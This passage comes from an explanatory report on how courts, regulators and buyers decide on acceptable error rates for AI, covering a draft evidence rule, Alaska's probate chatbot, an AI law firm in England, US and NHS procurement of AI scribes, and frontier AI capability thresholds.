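- someone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- the system keeps records that would let others reproduce or audit its output;
- people independent of the developer have evaluated the system;
- the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

The error rate would matter most for systems that nobody can explain. The draft note advises judges to find such a system unreliable in most cases, but a party could overcome this by having an expert show how the developer trained it and that it seldom makes mistakes. A measured error rate would then replace an explanation of how the system works, but judges could disagree on whether 1% or 5% was low enough.

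The party offering the evidence must convince the judge that the method is "more likely than not" reliable. This standard sets how sure the judge must be, but not how accurate the method must be. A judge could be 60% sure that a system's error rate is below 1%, or completely sure that it is 30%. Which of these is acceptable depends only on what the judge considers reliable.

The committee also held back a draft rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. It would require a party who called a recording fake to first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it was. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee saw little urgency because, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports, only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced such a challenge.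 That figure excludes fakes that nobody suspected, as does the count of fabricated citations. A majority of the judges surveyed favoured a rule anyway, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

### An unfinished rule

The committee planned to question technical experts and lawyers at a meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate and defence interests, proposed discussing whether either rule was necessary in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The group also asked how a party could challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee had worried about this too, and its draft note advises judges to consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

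Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project. It attributes this to concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. That falls short of a decision, and the Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

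*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them in order to prove that it is true. Bellin would extend the rule to what an AI system told them, so an officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Judges could still admit some AI statements, as they do with some human hearsay. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with software. But that may be a reason to exclude the statement, and judges who excluded it would at least not have to decide what counts as a low error rate.

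Meanwhile, judges must rely on the existing rules. Many of them consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, and its new edition has a chapter on AI. In *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, Dellefave (2026) writes that the manual presents judges as "AI gatekeepers" who will probably apply Rule 702 and *Daubert*.

### Why lawyers can agree a number for searches

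Document review never needed a special rule. Almost ten years before Rule 707, a contributor to the defence lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law argued for adding predictive coding (another name for TAR) to the federal rules. The proposal was not adopted, but parties wrote their own protocols and judges approved them.

They could do this partly because the error rate of a document search is easy to measure. The software makes a million similar decisions in one case, and a lawyer can check a sample of 3,000 within days. A face recognition match is a single decision about one person, so its error rate has to come from a study of other people and photographs. The two sides will argue about whether that study resembles the case.

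Higher recall in a document search costs more money, so the parties can also bargain over how much to spend. If they stop too early and the side that wanted the documents notices a gap, it can question witnesses or ask for a second search. Often both sides have documents to search, so each has a reason not to demand a standard it would struggle to meet. A criminal defendant cannot bargain with the prosecution in this way, and a false match may send him to prison.

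People still make the important decisions when courts accept a recall target for document searches. Any document the software finds must pass the rules of evidence, and jurors can read it. When a machine's conclusion is itself the evidence, jurors may have nothing to check it against, so courts have more reason to know its error rate. Judges could require anyone who offers AI output to disclose its rate of false matches under similar conditions, the upper confidence bound and how inconclusive answers were treated. This wouldn't require a national cut-off. The FDA already requires makers of skin cancer devices to print confidence intervals on their labels, even though dermatologists can check a device's result with a biopsy.

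## Legal help for the public: Alaska's probate chatbot and an AI law firm in England

Many people who go to court without a lawyer rely on general-purpose chatbots, according to a webinar notice from the National Center for State Courts, *AI tools, self-represented litigants & the future of access to justice*. Alaska's courts built a more limited chatbot that answers questions only about probate, and the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Both institutions restricted what the software could do but did not set an error rate it had to meet.

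### Alaska's three-month project

Probate is the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to explain the process and point people to the right forms. The NCSC supported the project with a grant, and the company LawDroid did the technical work. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was supposed to take three months but took well over a year. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) already described AVA as in its final testing phase.

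The main reason for the delay was the standard set by Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, who said that "we need to be 100% accurate". On other projects she tells her staff to release a basic version and improve it later, because they would never release anything if it had to be perfect. She made an exception for AVA because people would act on its answers, and a wrong or incomplete one could badly damage a family or an estate.

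AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, but it used outside information with every model the team tried. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though the state has no law school. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that early versions also inferred incorrect legal principles. In response, the team vetted the source material and rewrote it as question-and-answer pairs.

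Members of the public also tested AVA and complained that they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of its condolences. Grieving users are good judges of tone, but they could not be expected to notice a wrong answer about probate law, so the court needed its own staff to check for those errors.

### What 91 questions can prove, and what 16 can

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged how accurate and clear it was, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid then refined the system, and the team repeated the process several times. Neither the podcast's page nor NBC News gives AVA's score.

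Staff found the full test too slow to keep repeating, so they cut it to a core set of 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast's page. Jeannie Sato of the court said the set included questions that AVA had got wrong before, complicated questions, and basic ones that people would probably ask often. The shorter list, in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), begins with "My mom died and I don't know what to do" and includes how to transfer a mother's Native stock and which creditors to pay first.

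If AVA answered every question correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.2% with 91 questions, or 17% (about one answer in six) with 16. These limits come from the exact formula (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the rule of three, which approximates it, is too rough for a sample as small as 16. The table shows how likely each test is to reveal at least one error, assuming the questions are a random sample of what users ask.

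| True share of wrong answers | Chance that 16 questions reveal an error | Chance that 91 questions do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 60% |
| 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

The questions were not a random sample, though. The core set includes some that AVA had failed, which makes it harder than a typical set of questions. But LawDroid had also used the team's results to improve the answers, so AVA could do better on these questions than on new ones. These biases have opposite effects on the score, and the test can't show which is larger.

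The short test is better suited to checking whether an update has broken something. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, expects to need regular checks because AI companies keep replacing their models. Including old failures in these checks makes sense because they are the mistakes most likely to come back. The court should also ask each question several times. Runyon lists inconsistent responses among AVA's early problems, and a chatbot that is wrong one time in five will usually pass a single try.

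Almost all the cost of testing is staff time. Martin told NBC News that, under one setup, 20 questions cost about 11 cents. At that rate, AVA could answer all 91 for about 50 cents. If grading each answer took ten minutes, the full test would take about 15 hours and the short one less than three. Showing that the error rate was below 1% would take 300 answers, all correct, and 50 hours of grading. No test could prove the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted.

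"100% accurate" is also hard to define for some of these questions. Two careful lawyers could disagree about what a complete answer should include for someone whose mother has just died. A test that counts only false statements would miss an answer that leaves out a deadline.

People's Law School in British Columbia took a less demanding approach with Beagle+, a chatbot it launched in early 2024 to answer everyday legal questions. Its accuracy was 70% in trials with one OpenAI model, 90% with the next, and 99% after further work, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. Its developers had to correct mistakes including the common misconception that private car sales are always final. By early 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, and 79% of those who gave feedback found it helpful. If each user had asked one question and 1% of the answers were wrong, about 60 people would have received a wrong answer,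 and some of them may well have found the chatbot helpful.

### What AVA is allowed to answer

Marz originally wanted AVA to listen to someone's situation and guide them through it, as the court's human facilitators do. By January 2026 she had given this up, and told NBC News that the team was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion". She thought better models might change this.

AVA went live that month. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, AVA can explain types of probate case, wills, the duties of the person handling the estate, and which forms people may need. It cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, predict the result or review a completed form. It draws only on the court's webpages, and each answer links to its source pages.

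The court tells users that AVA may make mistakes and that they should check its answers against those pages. Checking works well for inventions like the law school, which the linked page will not mention. It works less well for omissions, because the user has to read the whole page to discover that a step is missing. Someone able to do that may have needed the chatbot only to find the page. Many users will probably skip the check, as did the lawyers who filed fabricated citations despite the risk to their licences.

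The boundary between information and advice is also hard to apply. In one question on the court's own test list, someone suspects that their brother pressured their mother into signing her will and asks how to respond, which is very close to asking for advice. AVA can describe how people challenge a will in general, but it has to detect when an answer would become advice and stop before that point.

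The court keeps transcripts of the questions and answers, and according to its FAQ, an outside organisation might audit them and publish a report. No report seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence of how accurate AVA has been since its launch.

### Garfield.Law's conditions

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) faced a different decision in 2025 because it was authorising someone else's system to do legal work for paying clients. The system, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract, and the system checks whether the client has a claim, whether it is too late to bring it, and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then draft a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before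 action for £7.50. If the debtor still refuses to pay, the system can prepare the case up to trial.

The SRA spent eight months reviewing the firm. In its SRA announcement, it described these safeguards:

- The system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm supervises claims more closely in the launch phase.
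- Named solicitors answer for every output and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm must carry insurance, like any other regulated law firm.

The ban on case law prevents invented citations, the error that has caused lawyers the most trouble. It probably limits this kind of work very little, because a claim for an unpaid invoice usually depends on what the parties agreed and whether the work was done. A firm that handled appeals could not work under the same ban.

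Client approval is a more limited safeguard. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder, says the client provides the facts and the system provides the knowledge of procedure. The client is well placed to notice a wrong date or amount, but a freelancer who has never sued anyone cannot tell whether a reply to a counterclaim has missed the best argument. The firm's solicitors have to catch that kind of mistake.

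At launch, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the system, but the SRA's announcement gives no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that about a year later, lawyers were still checking every document drafted with a language model before it went out. The firm has a strong reason to stop checking every document, because even a few minutes of a solicitor's time cost more than a £2 letter brings in.

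Young now says that lawyers so rarely change anything that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He gives no figure for how often they approve documents unchanged, and as with the agreement rates in Utah's prescription pilot, frequent approval could reflect lenient reviewers as well as good documents. The firm could test this by adding documents with deliberate mistakes to the review queue and counting how many the lawyers catch.

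The results so far do not show how many of Garfield's claims failed or how many of its documents contained errors. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports Garfield's own totals of more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved, or about £830 per claim started. In 2026 a freelance consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, won £7,000 at a trial that the system had prepared. A human barrister argued the case, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the judgment is unreported.

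The SRA did not ask for an error rate because it sets the standards solicitors must meet without prescribing how they meet them. *Misuse of AI* (2026), an SRA warning notice, explains this approach. Solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and those who ignore the notice risk discipline. The SRA therefore does not have to measure the software, but it may learn about a fault only after a client has complained.

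### Errors inside the boundary

An institution can reasonably limit a tool's scope instead of setting an acceptable error rate when it knows which errors are most dangerous but lacks the resources to measure how often they happen. A scope limit is also much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether Garfield proposes case law but would need weeks to measure the accuracy of its letters.

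Narrowing a tool can also make it look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 300 questions about a user's own case. If the chatbot declines those 300, its error rate drops from 5% to 1.4%. The people who asked them get no answer, and the error rate leaves them out, just as IDx-DR's sensitivity left out patients whose photographs the software rejected. An institution that narrows a tool should publish how many people it turns away and where it sends them.

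The system also has to detect when a case falls outside its limits. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which applies immigration rules through fixed logic and passes questions of judgement to a human. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, warns that such a system may miss facts that trigger an exception its rules do not contain. The person would then get a confident answer that ignores the exception, and a test made up only of ordinary cases would not reveal the problem.

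Limits are harder to set for tools that an institution does not control. Marz's team tried to sort the public's uses of AI into red, amber and green. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) reports that the team found this very difficult, even after several drafts, because the same use can be low-risk in one context and high-risk in another.

### Is an imperfect tool better than none?

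Taquidir could not afford lawyers to pursue her claim, and Young says that without Garfield there would have been no case. Her realistic alternative was to write off £7,000, so comparing Garfield with a good solicitor would have been irrelevant, even if a good solicitor makes fewer mistakes.

The opposing argument is that people without lawyers are the least able to protect themselves from a bad answer. Thomson Reuters points out that AI can omit key steps and that these litigants may lack the experience to notice. Someone who pays creditors in the wrong order because of a chatbot's answer may be worse off than someone who was confused and asked the court clerk.

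Both arguments fit into one calculation. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, G the benefit of a right answer and H the harm of a wrong one, each compared with what the person would have done without the tool. Offering the tool does more good than harm on average if (1 − e) × G is greater than e × H, which rearranges to:

e < G / (G + H)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool is worth offering at any error rate below 10%. If users notice and ignore half of the wrong answers, the harm is halved and the limit rises to about 18%. So if people have trouble spotting mistakes, that is a good reason to demand a lower error rate. Demanding zero errors would make sense only if a right answer were worth nothing because people could get equally good help elsewhere.

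The comparison therefore depends on what people would otherwise do. Someone who would have found the right page on the Alaska court's website gains little from AVA, but someone who would have asked a general chatbot about Alaskan probate could gain a lot, even if AVA is sometimes wrong. The court may still have been right to spend an extra year on testing, given the errors it was finding, but people in the second group had to manage without AVA during that year.

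The calculation leaves out everyone except the user. A wrong answer about probate can harm an heir or a creditor who never used the chatbot, and a mistaken debt claim harms the person who has to defend against it. Young argues that defendants benefit from Garfield because they receive properly presented claims. That may be true of most of them, but software that makes suing cheaper will also produce more claims, some of them bad. Debtors get nothing in return for that risk, so being better than no help for the user is not enough to justify the software to them.

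The acceptable error rate also depends on what recourse people have after a mistake. *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27* (Dino, 2026) describes a review commissioned by the board that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales. The review found that people who get AI help through a law firm have professional oversight and a way to complain, while people who use a legal AI tool directly may have neither. AVA gives its users a warning and a link. Because Garfield is a law firm, its clients have a solicitor who is responsible for mistakes and an insurer to pay for them, which makes it more reasonable to offer them an imperfect service.

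Alaska could make up for some of this with the transcripts it already holds. Court staff could grade a random sample of 300 answers, which would test the chatbot on the questions people really ask, something neither the list of 91 nor the core set can do. The grading would take fifty hours and give the court an error rate to publish beside the warning.

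## Government and hospital purchasing: accuracy as a condition of contract

If no regulator limits a system's errors, the organisation buying it can set a limit in the contract. The US government and England's National Health Service (NHS) tell public bodies how to check AI products, but let each buyer decide what error rate is acceptable.

### What US agencies must do before using AI

On April 3, 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), imposes its strictest requirements on "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including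 diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets government benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a human checks the output.

Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment that compares it with the agency's existing process. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal decisions that harm them.

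An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

M-25-21 does not specify an acceptable error rate. It tells agencies to plan for stopping a high-impact system that is not "performing at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what level is appropriate. The signature on the impact assessment at least records who made that decision.

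Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

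Waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies can avoid the tests without one. They classify their own systems, and the requirements don't apply to uses they classify as not high-impact. The Department of Energy changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories from high-impact to not high-impact. This may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the basis for an important decision.

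### What the contract must contain

M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. These contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the data in real use and stay hidden from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune its product to the test.

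The memorandum's terms on results are weaker. It only "encourages" agencies to link payment to performance and to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. An agency could therefore comply with the memorandum by signing a contract that gives it full rights to measure errors but sets no limit on them.

### The veterans' hospitals

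The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest health system in the United States, told FedScoop that it had met the April deadline. Its public inventory included compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, such as tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. The department had retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage.

One of VA's largest recent AI purchases is the AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes. VA chose its suppliers partly through a competition it launched in 2023. Andrea Fox's *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout* described a plan to test two scribes in working VA clinics under fixed-price contracts. Nuance later dropped out and Knowtex replaced it (Fierce Healthcare, *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*). In June 2025, VA awarded Abridge a contract worth up to $5,369,500 without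 open bidding (OrangeSlices AI, *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution*, 2025). Knowtex (2025) put the value of its own contract at $15 million.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) first tried AI scribes at about ten medical centres and is now extending them to every facility. VA classed the scribes as high-impact, so it had to test them before use and monitor them afterwards. Clinicians must also review and approve each note. VA does not seem to have published the scribes' error rate in its own clinics or the rate it would accept.

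VA treated two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, differently, although its staff use them for much the same work. It had not classed them as high-impact, so none of the required safeguards applied. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

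The inspectors also searched VA's system for reporting patient safety incidents, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, and staff reporting a wrong dose might not know that a chat tool had introduced it. VA also could not identify which notes staff had written with AI. Even if it had set an acceptable error rate, it could not have checked whether the tools met it, because it could not count the errors or the notes.

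VA's claim to have met the deadline can still be true, because it covers only the uses that VA classed as high-impact. The department agreed to the inspectors' recommendations, though to the first only "in principle". It plans to finish its new guidance on chat tools by April 2027, a year after the federal deadline. One official had told the inspectors that federal policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in this case meant the individual doctor, who has the least opportunity to notice a pattern of errors.

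### What the NHS asks of AI scribes

England has a more detailed procedure for buying scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to prepare a safety case under a standard called DCB0129. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its stated use. The hospital or practice that installs the scribe must then prepare its own safety case under a second standard, DCB0160, along with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It should ask the supplier for evidence on errors and omissions, and collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the supplier's.

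Buyers should define measures of accuracy and of uptime, the share of time the system is available, according to the guidance. The guidance suggests 99.9% for uptime, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, but gives no figure for accuracy. Uptime is much easier to specify because both sides can check it in a log.

Suppliers can join a national registry, which had 30 members according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. They certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete and does not endorse the products. Before the registry existed, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes sold in the UK, concluded that clinicians might struggle to verify whether a product was a registered medical device or met NHS safety standards.

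The rules on device registration have also changed. According to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, NHS England's position in June 2025 was that any scribe that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published contrary guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, but one that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not.

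The classification depends partly on marketing. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises becomes a medical device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis", although the claim doesn't change its error rate. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, which limits what patients lose from the change. But makers of ordinary scribes no longer have a device manufacturer's legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA, so more now depends on what buyers put in their contracts.

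### Writing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a test a product must pass before the buyer pays for it or uses it. Published error rates can help a buyer write one for an AI scribe, but only if the buyer first decides which errors matter. Asgari and colleagues found invented content in about 1.5% of sentences in AI-drafted notes. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, 44% of these inventions were "major", meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The scribe also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major.

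Major inventions therefore appeared in about 0.66% of sentences (1.5% × 44%). If they fell independently, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0066)^30 ≈ 18%

A vendor could describe this product as 98.5% accurate, although nearly one draft in five would contain a fabricated statement that might affect a patient's care. Review by clinicians reduces the risk, but if they caught half of these statements, about 9% of final notes would still contain one. They would probably catch fewer omissions, because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

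A hospital's clause might read: "In a random sample of 300 consultations at this hospital, no more than 21 unedited notes may contain an invented or missing statement that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment." Two clinicians who do not work for the vendor would compare each note with the recording. The limit is 21 because, by the binomial formula, a scribe that made such an error in 10% of notes would pass only about 5% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The table gives the equivalent limits for other error rates and a smaller sample.

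| Error rate to rule out | Most notes with a serious error, of 100 | Most notes with a serious error, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 21 |
| 20% | 13 | 48 |

The smaller sample costs less to check but rejects more good products. A scribe with a true error rate of 5% would pass the 10% test about 95% of the time with 300 notes, but only 44% of the time with 100. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every note, checking 300 notes would take 150 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that would cost $22,500, or about 0.4% of the maximum value of VA's contract with Abridge.

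To choose between these error rates, the buyer should have clinicians write notes for some of the same consultations and mix these with the AI's notes. If 15% of the clinicians' notes contain a serious error, a limit of 5% could exclude a scribe that would improve the records. The reviewers also need worked examples of what counts as serious, because the results of Fox, Markham and colleagues' scribe audit varied enormously with the strictness of the review.

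NHS England warns that scribes may do worse with certain accents and with speech disorders, so accuracy for these patients needs a separate check. If only 30 of the 300 consultations involve such patients, finding no errors in those 30 would still be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. The buyer should therefore deliberately include more of these patients.

A vendor that fails the test can reasonably adjust its product and try again, provided the hospital uses fresh consultations. But unlimited attempts would let an inaccurate product pass by chance. A scribe with a true error rate of 8% has about a 30% chance of passing each time, and about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The contract should therefore limit the number of retests. It should also require a new test whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

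### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

European law will give some buyers declared accuracy figures to start from. Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy, also makes providers of high-risk systems declare their accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the technical documentation must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for. National authorities will be able to fine providers up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

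A buyer can write the declared accuracy figure into the contract and test the product against it. Comparing products will be harder because each provider chooses its own metrics, such as errors per sentence or per note. Article 15 may not apply to many scribes, since medical software is generally high-risk under the Act only if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2026 to listed uses such as policing and education, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, a hospital buying diagnostic software in December 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 15.

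### Who pays for a mistake

A warranty is a promise that a product will perform as described, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses. Software vendors often warrant only that a product will broadly match its documentation, and cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. Suppose a clinic pays £20,000 a year for an AI scribe, and a patient wins £500,000 because a note left out an allergy. If that cap applied, the clinic or its insurer would have to pay at least £480,000.

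The law does not reliably make vendors pay when errors by their AI systems harm patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an article on American law, explains that courts have been reluctant to hold software developers liable for defective products, so injured patients can end up suing doctors and hospitals instead. Some legal experts think a hospital could also be negligent if it failed to vet an AI system properly. NHS England warns that an NHS organisation may remain liable to patients even if the supplier caused the error, and advises buyers to set out responsibilities in the contract.

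Vendors can reasonably limit their promises because they do not control where a doctor puts the microphone or whether anyone reads the draft. Making a vendor guarantee every note would be unfair, but the vendor could guarantee the error rate in a sample that both sides had agreed on. The buyer could withhold part of the fee after a failed audit and end the contract without penalty after a second. Enforcing these remedies costs much less than a lawsuit, and the buyer can use them before a patient is harmed.

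### Can purchasing power replace regulation?

A large buyer can test an AI scribe on its own patients, repeat the test after every update and stop paying if the results get worse. Regulators move more slowly and may not examine a product at all if it is not a medical device. The VA has enough patients and money to demand almost any test it wants.

But VA has not always used this power. It gave staff two chat tools for clinical work without the safeguards it applied to scribes. A buyer that wants a new tool quickly has a conflict of interest when it decides how strictly to test the tool, and the patients who bear the consequences are not party to the contract.

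Most buyers have much less power. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* notes that how contracts divide liability depends on each side's bargaining and market power, and a family practice has little of either, so it will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It may also be unable to run a useful test. With 50 notes, it could rule out a 10% error rate only if it found no more than one serious error, and a scribe with a true rate of 5% would fail that test almost three times in four.

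Small buyers could rely on larger buyers' test results if they could see them. The Office of Management and Budget has told agencies to build a shared collection of purchasing tools and knowledge, but only federal executive agencies can use it. Contracts must allow an agency to share a vendor's test results internally, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them. A community hospital may therefore have to evaluate an AI scribe from scratch even if VA has already tested it.

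NHS England is well placed to fix this because its suppliers are already on one register. Testing all 30 scribes on 300 consultations each, with two reviewers per note, would take about 4,500 hours, or less than three years of one person's full-time work. Each practice would still need to check that the scribe worked with its own patients' accents and microphones, but it could use a much smaller sample to look for obvious problems.

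## How risk thresholds for frontier AI are set now

A hospital can count the wrong notes in a sample of 300, but companies building frontier AI, the most capable models, also have to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. For example, a model might help a terrorist make a weapon, or it might break into a bank's computers without being asked. Most of these companies set a level of capability at which they add safeguards, but they seldom state how much risk they will accept once the safeguards are in place.

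### Limits on ability

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. An example would be "no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people."

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced. Most companies wrote capability thresholds, although the promise seems to describe risk thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 companies' policies.

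A developer can test a model's abilities in a laboratory before releasing it. But to estimate the probability of a disaster, the developer would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will stop them, and how much damage will result when the safeguards fail.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes thresholds from three developers, and the table gives one from each. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences.

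| Developer and subject | What the model can do at the threshold | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" for cyber | "Identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | September 2025 |
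| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | April 2026 |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but it doesn't quantify "severe". Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, when it removed an entry that had left the exact threshold undecided.

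Words like "significantly" also leave a lot to the company's judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold in the table. It also conceded that "many models already" gave the significant help described in its higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if that threshold was taken at face value. It considered this reading too literal and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this in public, but a threshold does not bind a company much if it can be reinterpreted after a model seems to have crossed it.

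*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes established risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before it analyses any particular risk. The paper finds that the safety practices emerging in frontier AI often don't fit this process and may even undermine it.

### Which world to compare with

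Several thresholds depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI also considers what other developers have released.

Whether a model's marginal risk looks acceptable can depend on the baseline. Suppose one company releases a model that criminals use to steal an extra $10 billion a year, and a second company then releases an equally capable one. The second model could be responsible for billions in losses compared with a world that has neither, but may add almost nothing compared with a world that already has the first. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps growing, much as medical devices could get slightly worse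 along a chain of predicates. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this, but it may lead a company to withhold a model that would make no practical difference.

### Putting a price on cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues try to express the developers' cyber thresholds in a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

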